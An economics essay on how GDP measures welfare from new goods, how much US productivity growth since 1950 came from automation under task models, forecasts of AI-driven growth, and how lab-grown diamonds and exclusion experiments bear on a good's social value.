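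Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to the growth of American welfare, and that improvements in smartphones added about 0.63. Brynjolfsson (2025) says the method gives a lower bound on what a new good adds to growth. For comparison, the 15% that light added in Britain equals about 0.07 points a year over two centuries, though that figure is weighted by spending on light, so it leaves out most of the surplus.

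There is good reason to treat the survey answers with care, because people can ask for far more to give something up than they would pay to keep it. Their income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for. Someone who earns $30,000 a year cannot pay $50,000 a year for a search engine but may well refuse to give it up for less than that.

The answers also depend on whether other people keep using the service. Suppose ten friends arrange everything through one service. Each might want $40 a month to quit while the others stayed, but only $5 if all ten quit together. Their answers add up to $400 a month, but they would lose only $50 a month in total if the service disappeared. The other $350 is the loss each would feel from being the only one left out, which the survey counts as a benefit of the service.

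Adding up the values of several goods can also overstate their benefit. Someone who gives up a smartphone loses the apps on it, so a total that includes both the phone and the apps counts some of the benefit twice. Switching to something new does not always make people better off, either. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that if statisticians counted a gain each time fashion moved from short skirts to long ones and back, measured welfare would rise for ever, even though each new fashion takes away the appeal of the old.

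### When perfectly measured GDP goes wrong

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, accepts that perfect surveys of this kind would solve the usual problem with new goods, but argues that real GDP could still grow more slowly in a future where everyone is better off.

Real GDP growth reliably tracks how well off people are only if everyone wants the same mix of goods at every level of income. With such preferences, which economists call homothetic, someone with twice the income buys twice as much of everything. But actual preferences follow Engel's law, meaning that richer people spend a smaller share of their income on food. When the mix changes as people get richer, a new good can come to account for most spending, and if its quantity grows slowly, it lowers real GDP growth.

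Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, and 5% more of it each year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food in a day, so as it becomes plentiful, they spend a growing share of their money on music. Measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

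Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, has a starker example with an old good and a new one. It is easiest to follow if all growth is continuous. The benefit that people get is:

benefit = ln(units of the old good) + units of the new good

Each doubling of the old good adds the same amount of benefit, so its marginal value halves every time its quantity doubles. A unit of the new good is always worth the same.

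In year 0 people have one unit of the old good. Machines then take over all production, and the new good becomes possible to make. Both goods cost the same, and productivity in each rises 30% a year. A second unit of the old good would be worth less than a unit of the new one, so people put all the extra capacity into the new good. After 14 years, capacity has risen by a factor of e^(0.3 × 14), or 67. People have one unit of the old good and 66 of the new, and real GDP has grown at 30% a year throughout.

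Suppose productivity in the old good starts to grow at 100% a year, while productivity in the new good stops growing. The old good's share of spending stays at 1/67, because its marginal value falls exactly as fast as its quantity rises. Real GDP therefore grows by 100% ÷ 67, or about 1.5% a year.

If nobody had invented the new good, all capacity would have gone into the old one, and GDP would have grown at 30% and then at 100%. The table compares the two cases, setting GDP to 1 and benefit to 0 in year 0.

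| Year | GDP with the new good | Benefit with the new good | GDP without it | Benefit without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 67 | 66 | 67 | 4 |
| 24 | 77 | 76 | 1,470,000 | 14 |

After year 14, benefit rises by one unit a year in both worlds. The people with the new good permanently stay about 61 units ahead in benefit, while their GDP falls further behind every year. By year 24, their GDP is 19,000 times smaller than the other world's.

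Measured growth also depends on the order in which goods become more plentiful, even if people start and finish with the same quantities. Economists call this path dependence. With the same preferences, suppose people start with one unit of each good and end with 100 of the old and three of the new. If the old good grows first, it accounts for half of all spending throughout its hundredfold rise, which multiplies GDP by 10. The increase in the new good then doubles GDP, so GDP grows 20-fold in total. If the new good grows first, GDP doubles, but the old good's share of spending falls to a quarter. Its hundredfold rise then multiplies GDP by only 3.2, so GDP grows 6.3-fold in total.

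Quartets have the same effect. If people invented them, enjoyed them for a century and then lost them, they would have as much food as if quartets had never existed, but their GDP would be lower.

### Is this just Baumol again?

Jess Riedel, commenting on the 2025 essay, argued that its result is the Baumol effect in another form. If people could always have made the new good, with productivity in it growing slowly all along, nobody would want any at first because the old good would still be worth more. Once the old good became plentiful, the new one would act as Baumol's slow sector and reduce growth. This explanation depends on what people want, not on novelty or automation. Riedel concluded that the past is a reasonable guide to the future, because there is no special reason for wants to shift just when AI arrives.

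Trammell was happy to call it the Baumol effect, and he added "new goods" to his title during the exchange. Those who expect the Baumol effect to hold back growth from AI usually point to something that only humans can do, and critics answer that few such things exist. Trammell defended a point he thinks people miss, that growth can slow even when machines make everything, as they do in his example. He also denied that it would be a coincidence for new goods to arrive as old ones are automated, because the same technology makes both possible.

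In the 2026 essay he gives two reasons why an economy with more kinds of goods might record less growth. Researchers have to divide their efforts among more products, so each product improves more slowly. Producers also make new goods in small numbers at first, so any learning by doing is slow.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Trammell said in 2025 that he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from full automation, and that they could add to it if they improved faster than average. By August 2026 he saw a one-in-two chance that growth would never exceed about ten times today's rate. That includes a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, will come to limit GDP for good.

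John Wentworth argues in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* that real GDP grows smoothly because its weights keep shifting toward goods that technology has not yet transformed. He therefore disagrees with people who take the smooth curve as evidence that technology, including AI, will also advance smoothly. After a huge jump in AI, paintings by the old masters would be as scarce as ever, and goods like them would dominate the figures.

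This holds better for gradual change, such as the two-century fall in the price of light, than for a sudden jump. If a good that made up a tenth of all spending became a thousand times more plentiful within a year, output at the old prices would rise about a hundredfold. The official index takes the geometric average of growth at old and new prices, so it would rise about tenfold even if output at the new prices barely grew.

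Wentworth suggests that GDP measured at 1960 prices shows how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell disagrees, because if someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that ran on it, output measured at last year's prices would rise enormously while the world looked much the same. Riedel notes that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949. At that price, a year's output of transistors today would be worth vastly more than everything else people make.

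Trammell thinks GDP is useful for comparing real places and times. People in countries with higher GDP are nearly always better off than people in poorer ones, and the same is true of later decades compared with earlier ones. He objects to using GDP to compare different courses that technology might take. Any estimate of how much growth came from automation does this, because it compares the actual economy with one in which automation never happened.

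## The US economy since 1950: how much growth came from automation

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. The growth rate barely changed as Americans electrified their factories, replaced horses with engines and put computers on their desks. Automation may add little to growth, or growth might have slowed without these inventions, a possibility Jones (2026) raises in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Deciding between these explanations requires a model of what automation does, to estimate how the economy would have grown if automation had stopped.

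### Output as a set of tasks

The task model treats production as a set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. Aghion and colleagues trace the idea to Joseph Zeira, who in 1998 assumed that plenty of one task can make up for little of another (an elasticity of substitution of one). Under that assumption, automating more tasks permanently raises the growth rate, because firms can use the extra output to build more machines, and the machines can do more of the work. If technology improves by 1% a year and machines do a third of the work, measured by cost, output per worker grows by 1.5% a year. If machines do half, it grows by 2%.

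Machines took over many tasks in the US during the twentieth century, yet for most of that time neither the growth rate nor the share of income going to the owners of machinery rose much. The model doesn't fit this history, so economists have changed it in two ways. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo add new tasks for people, which may appear as fast as machines take over the old ones. Aghion and colleagues make tasks hard to substitute for one another, which produces the Baumol effect.

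The tasks that improve least then limit total output, which makes them the economy's weak links. Timothy Taylor retells the standard example in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026). In 1986, cold weather made the rubber seals of the space shuttle *Challenger* brittle, and the shuttle exploded despite the quality of its other parts.

Suppose an economy has two tasks, each accounting for half of all costs, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.3. Doubling the output of one task raises total output by 25%. Even an unlimited amount of that task raises total output by only 35%, because the output of the other task hasn't changed. With Zeira's elasticity of one, doubling the output of one task would raise total output by 41%, and an unlimited amount of it would make total output unlimited.

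In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use computers as evidence that σ is low. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The share of private business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom, and has since dropped to 3.0%. Estimates of how easily firms substitute machinery for labour are also low, averaging 0.3 in one review and ranging from 0.4 to 0.7 in recent work. These estimates are upper bounds on σ, because they include the effect of handing whole tasks to machines.

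### Hulten's theorem and its limits

When a task becomes slightly cheaper, total output rises by the task's share of all costs times the percentage saved, a rule named after Charles Hulten. If a task accounts for 10% of all costs and becomes 5% cheaper, output rises by 0.5%. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of this rule to estimate how much AI will add to GDP, based on the fraction of tasks it affects and the average saving on each.

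The rule is misleading for large improvements because a task's share of costs shrinks as the task gets cheaper. The table shows a task that starts at 10% of costs, assuming that σ is 0.3 and that workers and machines can move freely to other tasks.

| Productivity in the task multiplies by | Output gain: 10% × cost saving | Output gain if the share stayed at 10% | Actual output gain | Task's share of costs afterwards |
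|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 6% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% | 13% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 16% | 0.1% |

Multiplying the share by the cost saving underestimates the gain, because the result can never exceed the 10% share and leaves out what people do with the resources they free up. Compounding the gain at the original share greatly overestimates it. The two methods give nearly the same answer for a 10% improvement, but American machines have improved for seventy years, so an estimate of their contribution has to account for changes in the shares.

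### Machines improved, people mostly didn't

Jones and Tonetti do this for the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, for farming over nearly the same years, and for computers, motor vehicles, retail and software publishing from 1987 to 2017. The latest version of their paper, dated 29 March 2026, still carries a warning that the numbers may change.

Growth in total factor productivity is the output growth left over after subtracting the growth of machinery and labour, each weighted by its share of income. In private business it averaged 1.2% a year. The rest of the growth in output came from more workers and more machinery.

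Official statistics cover output, hours and income, but nobody records which tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti estimated this in what they call a "heroic measurement". They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 tasks per sector that were essential in 1950 and still are, such as painting the outside of a car. They then used a language model to classify whether machines did each task in each decade. By this count, machines did a third of private business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

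To get from there to productivity, Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is 0.3 and that firms tend to automate the tasks with above-average labour costs. They defend the second assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as chess or long calculations, is often easy to automate, while walking and seeing are not.

Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. As machines take over tasks, the same people concentrate on fewer of them, and since every task is essential, more labour on each remaining task raises output. In the model, this adds the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), or 1.7% ÷ 0.7 = 2.4% a year, slightly more than the total. That leaves at most −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and every other source of progress.

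So nearly all the productivity growth must come from machines improving faster than people:

productivity growth = people's improvement and other progress + machinery's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

For private business, the calculation is 1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. In every sector Jones and Tonetti study, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

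The estimate that people hardly improved leaves out gains from longer schooling, which the official statistics count under labour. Jones and Tonetti also think today's graduate would probably not be much better than a 1950 graduate at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer.

### Nothing on the day, a lot later

They find that replacing a person with a machine adds almost nothing to productivity at the moment of the switch, because a firm switches as soon as the machine is slightly cheaper. Suppose a task costs $10 by hand, and the cost of doing it by machine falls from $10.01 to $9.99. The firm switches and saves one cent.

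The gain from automating a task comes after the switch, because the task then improves at the speed of machines. If a machine and a person cost the same at the switch, and the machine then improves 3.6% a year faster than the person would, the machine will do the job for about half the cost of a person after 19 years. This assumes that wages and the cost of machine time don't change. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new companies. Apple and Google added almost nothing in their first year, but a great deal if you count everything they have done since.

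The result depends on change being gradual. If a machine arrives that is already much cheaper than the people it replaces, it also produces a gain on the first day.

To measure the gains from automation after 1950, Jones and Tonetti imagine that firms could keep and improve the machines they had that year but could not automate any more tasks. The third of tasks that machines already did would have become almost free. Machinery's share of income, which was actually 42% in 2023, would have fallen to nearly zero, and people would have kept doing the other two-thirds of tasks at nearly the 1950 pace. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Productivity rose about 2.4-fold over the 73 years, but without further automation it would have risen by about 12% at most.

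| Sector | Last automation allowed in | Productivity growth per year | Minimum gap between machines and people, points per year | Minimum share of growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Farming | 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software publishing | 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

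The individual industries lose less mainly because the freeze starts 37 years later, so losses have less time to build up. Farming loses about as much growth as motor vehicles or retail, roughly one percentage point a year, but from a much higher starting rate.

The shares of growth attributed to each cause add up to more than 100%, so other causes account for more than the 13% left over from the 87%. Growth would also have disappeared if firms had gone on automating but machines had never improved faster than people. Both were necessary, so most of the growth can be attributed to either one.

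Jones and Tonetti also assume that each kind of task would have improved at its actual rate in the frozen economy. That is doubtful. Improvement could have been faster, since inventors who couldn't automate anything new would presumably have put more effort into making people better at their work. It could also have been slower, since a poorer country would have paid for fewer inventors.

### How firm the numbers are

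The estimates have changed between drafts. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more and the lost growth at "essentially all". They said the weakest part of their results was ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, reports that at a talk in February they attributed around half of past growth to automation. The March version puts the gap at 3 points and the lost growth at 87%.

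The estimate depends a fair amount on σ. With σ at 0.1, the lost growth in private business is 57% instead of 87%. With σ at 0.5, it exceeds 100%, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

The automation rate matters far more. If machines took over tasks at half ChatGPT's estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The true gap could still be large, but we could no longer infer that from this method, and almost all the productivity growth could have come from sources other than automation. A language model's judgement of how firms worked in 1957 is weak evidence for a result that sensitive. Until someone checks the automation rates against factory and office records, the 87% is what the task model implies if they are about right. Whatever the rates, automating a task brings no gain at the switch and a large gain later.

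### Jobs removed for little gain

Acemoglu and Restrepo are concerned instead with the demand for workers, which they argue automation affects in two opposite ways. It reduces demand by taking over tasks that people did. It also makes production cheaper, which leaves buyers with more money to spend, and some of that spending creates work elsewhere. Whether workers gain overall depends on how much cheaper production becomes.

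If a supermarket replaces $100 of checkout labor with kiosks that cost $95, $100 of wages disappears and only $5 is freed for spending on other things. If the kiosks cost $20, $80 is freed. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first case "so-so automation". Self-checkout, the example in *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023), is a good one because customers still do the scanning, unpaid, and GDP leaves out their time.

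Early twentieth-century car-making, by contrast, raised output so much that it expanded the oil, steel and chemical industries and made new kinds of shops and services possible. It also created design, technical and clerical tasks inside the factories. New tasks like these are the other way demand for workers recovers. Many of the fastest-growing occupations of recent decades, such as network engineer or MRI radiologist, did not exist eighty years ago.

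Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation and new tasks roughly kept pace with each other from about 1870 to 1970, and that automation then sped up while new tasks slowed. The evidence comes from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), which decomposes US industry data. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer the balance between automation and new tasks from changes in wages as a share of each industry's income, after allowing for changes in the cost of labour and machinery. If the wage share falls by more than those costs explain, machines have taken over more work than new tasks have added. *Automation and New Tasks* finds that demand for workers has grown more slowly over the last three decades because there were fewer new tasks, productivity grew more slowly, and machines displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing.

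### Two measurements that only partly conflict

The two pairs of economists agree that a firm may gain little on the day it switches a task from workers to a machine. Jones and Tonetti's example of a firm that saves a cent on a $10 task is so-so automation in its purest form. The switch becomes valuable if the machine keeps improving and stays so-so if it doesn't. Tractors have improved for a century, while a checkout kiosk still needs a shopper to find the barcode.

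Jones and Tonetti measure productivity, and they assume that every displaced worker finds other work. Their 87% figure could be right even if particular groups had long spells of unemployment or falling wages, which they don't try to measure. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure demand for labour. A falling wage share doesn't show whether the economy grew, for the same reason that the shirts' share of spending didn't.

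The two theories differ most in how they treat new tasks. Jones and Tonetti list only tasks that existed in 1950, so a network engineer's work appears, if at all, as a new way of doing something people already did. The automated share of such a list can only rise, but in Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory it can stay the same for a century because new tasks are added to the list. When Jones and Tonetti tried adding new products with their own new tasks, they report, many of the results were the same. They also point out that when weak links limit production, a new essential task can reduce output because it adds another possible bottleneck.

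The two papers also differ on timing. Jones and Tonetti's automation rate for private business has slowed slightly since 2000, while Acemoglu and Restrepo find that displacement accelerated over the last three decades. Each trend could have another explanation. The language model used for Jones and Tonetti's measure may identify tractors and robot arms more reliably than scheduling software. The wage share, which Acemoglu and Restrepo use to measure displacement, can also fall because firms gain the power to raise prices, even without more automation.

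So-so automation supports the sceptical argument better than abundance does. It explains how automation might remove jobs and add almost no output, without assuming that people lose interest in the goods. It cannot have been the typical case since 1950 if Jones and Tonetti's automation rates are roughly right, but the productivity data could not rule it out if the true rates were half as high.

### How fast growth can speed up

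Weak links would also limit future growth. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If it became free and unlimited, Jones and Tonetti calculate that GDP would rise by 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less than 1% with σ at 0.3. Cognitive work earns about a third of GDP. If machines did all of it, in unlimited amounts, output would rise by 18%. Conversable Economist reports a similar figure, 19%, from Jones's later journal article, for a case in which AI replaces half of all inputs.

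These figures assume that the rest of the economy stays the same and that the people who used to do the cognitive work do nothing. If they moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the number of workers in those jobs would double. On the same assumptions, with the existing machinery, output would then rise by about 48% instead of 18%. Most people who switched jobs, such as accountants who became electricians, would be less productive in their first year, so the rise after a sudden change would be somewhere between the two figures.

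Jones and Tonetti's long-run simulations let people move and add a feedback loop. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and that raises output again. If machines across the whole economy keep improving at the pace they have in private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend.

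If every machine improves as fast as the computer industry's machines have, growth in the model approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. In a newer run of this case, in Jones's slides from May 2026, growth is 13% in 2040.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, the Baumol effect eventually slows growth to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. With the private business figures, nobody could tell the two outcomes apart for the next 75 years.

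The strength of the feedback loop comes down to a single number, Φ. When it is below one, long-run growth is:

growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

When Φ is above one, growth explodes. The January estimate of Φ for private business was above one, and the March estimate was 0.95. If the population grows by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year, and 0.9 gives 9%. Φ rises with the automation rate, and if the true rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula puts Φ near 0.57 and long-run growth at about 1.3% a year. Their data therefore support a slow start much more strongly than any particular long-run growth rate.

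### When automation outruns the bottleneck

All of this assumes that the weak links are tasks done by people, who improve slowly. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts the model but rejects that premise. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing tasks such as rewiring old buildings, running kindergartens and caring for confused dementia patients at night for decades. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, and expects at least 30% growth by 2040. The remaining weak links would be things like energy, whose supply machines can expand.

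That shifts the argument from the value of σ, on which there is a century of evidence, to how soon robots can do general physical work, on which there is much less. Even with such robots, the economy might still face limits. Taylor notes that AI cannot create land or natural resources, and that firms and governments take time to reorganise.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model of a network of innovation by Davidson and colleagues. In this model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough.

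Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, propose a mechanism that could produce such speed. Machines learn a task from data that people generate by doing it. When tasks substitute poorly for one another, people have to keep doing large amounts of the tasks that machines do badly. That work produces the data machines need to take over these weak links.

If one task can easily substitute for another, firms may instead concentrate their machines on the tasks that already have plenty of data. Those tasks then generate even more data, and automation can stop partway unless what machines learn on one task carries over to others.

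Automation in this model may be quick at first, but it slows toward the end. With a fixed stock of machinery, each halving of the share of tasks that people do takes longer than the last. If the economy can add machinery, growth still explodes in finite time. Farboodi and colleagues give no dates. Unlike Jones and Tonetti, they have not fitted their model to American data.

In this scenario, wages rise for a while and then stagnate, even as output explodes. Weak links normally protect workers, because people who do scarce tasks can command high pay, but here machines take over those tasks as fast as rising productivity increases the demand for labour. Wages grow without limit only where tasks can easily substitute for one another and automation stays incomplete.

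## Diamonds and art prints: goods that lose value when anyone can have them

Diamonds are a better test than bread or lamplight of the claim that plenty destroys a good's social value, because bread and lamplight had little social value to lose. Couples buy diamonds partly for what they signal, and factories can now make stones that look the same as mined ones for a fraction of the price.

### A gem that takes weeks

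A laboratory-grown diamond has the same chemistry and look as a mined one. Some makers squeeze carbon in a press at high temperature, which imitates conditions deep underground. Others heat a carbon-rich gas until carbon settles in layers on a thin slice of diamond. Either method takes weeks, according to SBS News' *Welcome to the era of the 'very affordable' diamond* (2026), while mined diamonds took a billion years or more to form.

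A decade ago, lab-grown diamonds were a novelty at jewellers. They now typically cost 70–85% less than mined ones, and their wholesale price has fallen by more than 75% since 2022, according to Trivedi (2026), in *Diamond prices fall to two-decade low as lab-grown stones reshape market*. After a 75% price cut, total spending on them rises only if people buy more than four times as many. Randall (2026), in *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms*, describes how they have taken over the market for engagement and wedding rings.

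Mined diamonds became cheaper too. Randall puts the fall at 51% from the post-pandemic peak, while *Diamond Prices Hit Two-Decade Low as Lab-Grown Supply Reshapes Market*, in the trade publication Diamond World, puts wholesale prices 30–40% below their 2021 peaks. The estimates probably differ because the sources track different stones.

In 2018 De Beers, which dominated the diamond trade for most of the twentieth century, launched Lightbox, a brand of laboratory-grown diamond jewellery priced at a flat $800 a carat, far below what competitors charged. It hoped buyers would see these stones as fashion jewellery and keep choosing mined ones for engagement rings. Prices kept falling, and in 2025 the company announced that it would close the brand.

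De Beers has also cut supply, announcing in July 2026 a two-year pause at Venetia, its main South African mine. Jeff Rotman and Ahmed Ferdous describe the pause in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). They also cite a Bloomberg report that Anglo American was in talks to sell its 85% stake in De Beers for about $1 billion, which would value the whole company at about $1.2 billion.

In September De Beers' chief executive, Al Cook, said that prices of mined diamonds had begun to rise, because demand was growing in the United States and India while supply was falling by more than 10%. Cook has an interest in a recovery, and IDEX Online's *Natural Diamond Prices Starting to Rise, says De Beers CEO* notes that his account contrasts starkly with the company's half-year results.

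The switch to cheaper stones can produce a gain that real GDP doesn't include. Suppose a couple who would have bought a $5,000 mined diamond buys a $1,000 stone that looks identical and spends the other $4,000 on a holiday. If statisticians treat the stones as different goods, real GDP stays the same, because the couple still spends $5,000. But if the couple sees no difference between the stones, they have gained a holiday. The unchanged figure is right only if having a mined stone was worth an extra $4,000 to them.

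### Snob, bandwagon and Veblen effects

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that people gain standing through conspicuous consumption, meaning visible spending that others could not afford. One of his examples was a hand-made silver spoon that works no better than a machine-made one. He guessed that if the owner learned the spoon was a perfect machine-made imitation, the pleasure of using it would drop by 80 or 90%.

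Harvey Leibenstein analysed how such motives affect demand in *Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand* (1950). Suppose 50 couples in a town buy diamond rings at $5,000 each, and every $100 off the price brings in one more couple. If nobody cares what the neighbours have, cutting the price to $2,000 raises sales to 80.

A bandwagon effect makes people want a good more because others have it. If one more couple buys for every two extra rings in town, sales rise to 110. The lower price brings in 30 more couples, and another 30 buy because there are 60 extra rings in town.

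A snob effect makes people want a good less because others have it. Suppose a lower price would raise ring sales from 50 to 80 without this effect. If one couple drops out for every two extra rings sold, sales rise only to 70, because the 20 extra rings lead 10 couples to drop out.

A Veblen effect depends on a good's price, not the number of people who own it. Leibenstein separated the price a buyer pays from the "conspicuous price", which is what other people think the buyer paid. Suppose 40 of the original 50 couples wanted a ring only because everyone knew it cost $5,000. If the price falls to $2,000, those 40 couples drop out, 30 new couples buy rings, and sales fall from 50 to 40.

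| Effect | Demand curve | Rings sold at $5,000 | Rings sold at $2,000 | Spending at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 50 | 80 | $160,000 |
| Bandwagon | Flatter: sales respond more to price | 50 | 110 | $220,000 |
| Snob | Steeper: sales respond less to price | 50 | 70 | $140,000 |
| Veblen | Can slope upwards | 50 | 40 | $80,000 |

Leibenstein pointed out that a snob effect can never make a price cut reduce sales. If the town had no more rings than before, no couple would have a reason to stop buying. So when a good with a snob effect becomes cheaper, its real output still rises, although existing owners may enjoy theirs less. A price cut reduces output only when there is a strong Veblen effect.

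According to SBS News, ring owners now post the question "Does this look too big?" on social media. One reason is that onlookers used to assume a large stone was expensive, but now they may guess that it came from a factory.

### Cheap substitutes, lost prestige or a weak market

Mined diamond prices could have fallen simply because couples who wanted the look of a diamond found a cheaper way to get it. This explanation requires no change in tastes, and it implies that mined stones lose the most value where they compete most directly with laboratory-grown ones. *Diamond Market Splits as Mid-Tier Natural Stones Face Pressure*, in the trade publication Diamond World, reports this pattern, with smaller and commercial stones facing the competition and larger, higher-quality ones holding their value better.

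If mined diamonds have lost value because anyone can now wear something that looks like one, large mined stones should have lost value as well, since factories can make large stones. Large stones have held their value better than small ones, which counts against lost exclusivity as the main cause. This evidence is not decisive, because buyers of the finest stones may care more about a certificate of origin than about what strangers can see.

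Demand may also have been weak for reasons unrelated to factories. Diamond World lists weaker demand and excess supply alongside competition from laboratory-grown stones, and prices fell from an unusual peak. If Cook is right that mined diamond prices are recovering while laboratory-grown stones remain very cheap, weak demand probably explains part of the slump.

A rough calculation gives a limit on what lost prestige could explain. The price of a mined stone equals the price of a similar laboratory-grown one plus a premium for its origin. The table sets the 2022 mined price at $100, assumes that laboratory-grown prices have since fallen by 75%, and varies the fall in mined prices and today's gap between mined and laboratory-grown prices.

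| Fall in mined price | Laboratory-grown discount today | Mined price, 2022 → 2026 | Laboratory-grown price, 2022 → 2026 | Premium for origin, 2022 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | $100 → $50 | $60 → $15 | $40 → $35 |
| 50% | 85% | $100 → $50 | $30 → $7.50 | $70 → $42.50 |
| 35% | 70% | $100 → $65 | $78 → $19.50 | $22 → $45.50 |
| 35% | 85% | $100 → $65 | $39 → $9.75 | $61 → $55.25 |

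If mined prices halved, the premium for mined origin shrank, which accounts for between a tenth and just over half of the fall. Lost prestige and weak demand would together have to explain that part. If mined prices fell by only 35%, the premium may even have grown. These figures are inconclusive because they mix wholesale and retail prices and different kinds of stone, but they show that the price collapse alone is weak evidence of lost prestige.

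In every row, buyers still pay three to seven times as much for a mined stone as for one that looks the same to other people. If they wanted only to impress others, they would buy the cheaper stone and spend the savings on something else people can see. Imas and Madarász (2023) make this argument about diamonds and cubic zirconia, a cheap imitation, in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. They propose that people also enjoy, in private, having something that others want and cannot get.

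### Paying for other people's exclusion

Imas and Madarász write a person's value for a good as:

value = own taste + α × (the most by which anyone who cannot have the good wants it more than the owner does)

The second term is zero if no one excluded from owning the good wants it more than its owner does. The number α measures how much a person cares about others' unmet desire. Suppose someone values a print at $10, a person who cannot buy it would value it at $16, and α is 0.5. The print is then worth $13 to its owner, which is the original $10 plus half of the $6 difference.

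They tested this in four experiments with real purchases. In three of them, participants stated the most they would pay, the experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone whose figure exceeded the price drawn bought the good at that price. Since the stated figure doesn't affect the price, people gain nothing by misstating it.

| Study | People | Good and money | Result of excluding people |
|---|---|---|---|
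| 1 | 118, in a laboratory | Custom T-shirt; $15 from an earlier task | Median bid rose from $2.50 to $5 |
| 2 | 274, in a laboratory | Auction of the same T-shirt; $15 from an earlier task | Bids rose by 78 cents; the overall average was $1.41 |
| 3 | 446, online | Art print; $10, with one person in ten playing for real | Average bid rose from $3.67 to $4.35 as the number who might lose the chance to buy rose from one to three |
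| 4 | 100, online | The same print; $10, with everyone playing for real | Median bid rose from $4 to $6 |

In the first study, the experimenter rolled a die in front of the group, and people whose seat numbers came up lost the chance to buy, so everyone could see that the exclusion was random. Exclusion roughly doubled the median willingness to pay, which matches Imas's essay, but the average rose by nearly 50%. In the fourth study, the median rose by 50%, though the essay also describes that increase as a near doubling.

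In every version of the second study, only one T-shirt was for sale, so excluding people could not make the shirt scarcer. Excluding people at random still raised bids. When the experimenters instead excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, bids stayed close to those in an ordinary auction.

The third study tested the motive most directly. Each participant learned that three others might lose the chance to buy the print. The figures in the table come from participants who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did. In this group, 51% bid higher as exclusion rose, 29% did not change their bids, and 20% bid lower. Exclusion made no significant difference among participants who knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did.

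In this model, a good that becomes plentiful loses only part of its value. Once anyone can get the print cheaply, no one who wants it goes without, and its owner keeps only the value of looking at it. Judging by the medians, the T-shirt would lose half its value and the print a third.

In the fourth study, prints were worth more in total when everyone could have one, even though exclusion raised the average bid by 91 cents. Let m be the average bid when everyone can buy. Giving a print to all 100 people is then worth 100 × m, and giving one to only 60 of them is worth 60 × (m + 0.91), which is larger only if m is below $1.37. Half the participants bid $4 or more when everyone could buy, so m was at least $2.

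### When a machine makes the picture

In newer work with Graelin Mandel, Imas had people bid for physical art prints with different descriptions of how much AI had contributed. People valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-made print only 21% more. Imas concludes that people think of AI-made work as something anyone could reproduce, however few copies exist.

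Imas reports the two percentages without the sample size or the incentives, so they are weaker evidence than the four published experiments. If further studies confirm them, automation could reduce a good's social value even when the good stays rare.

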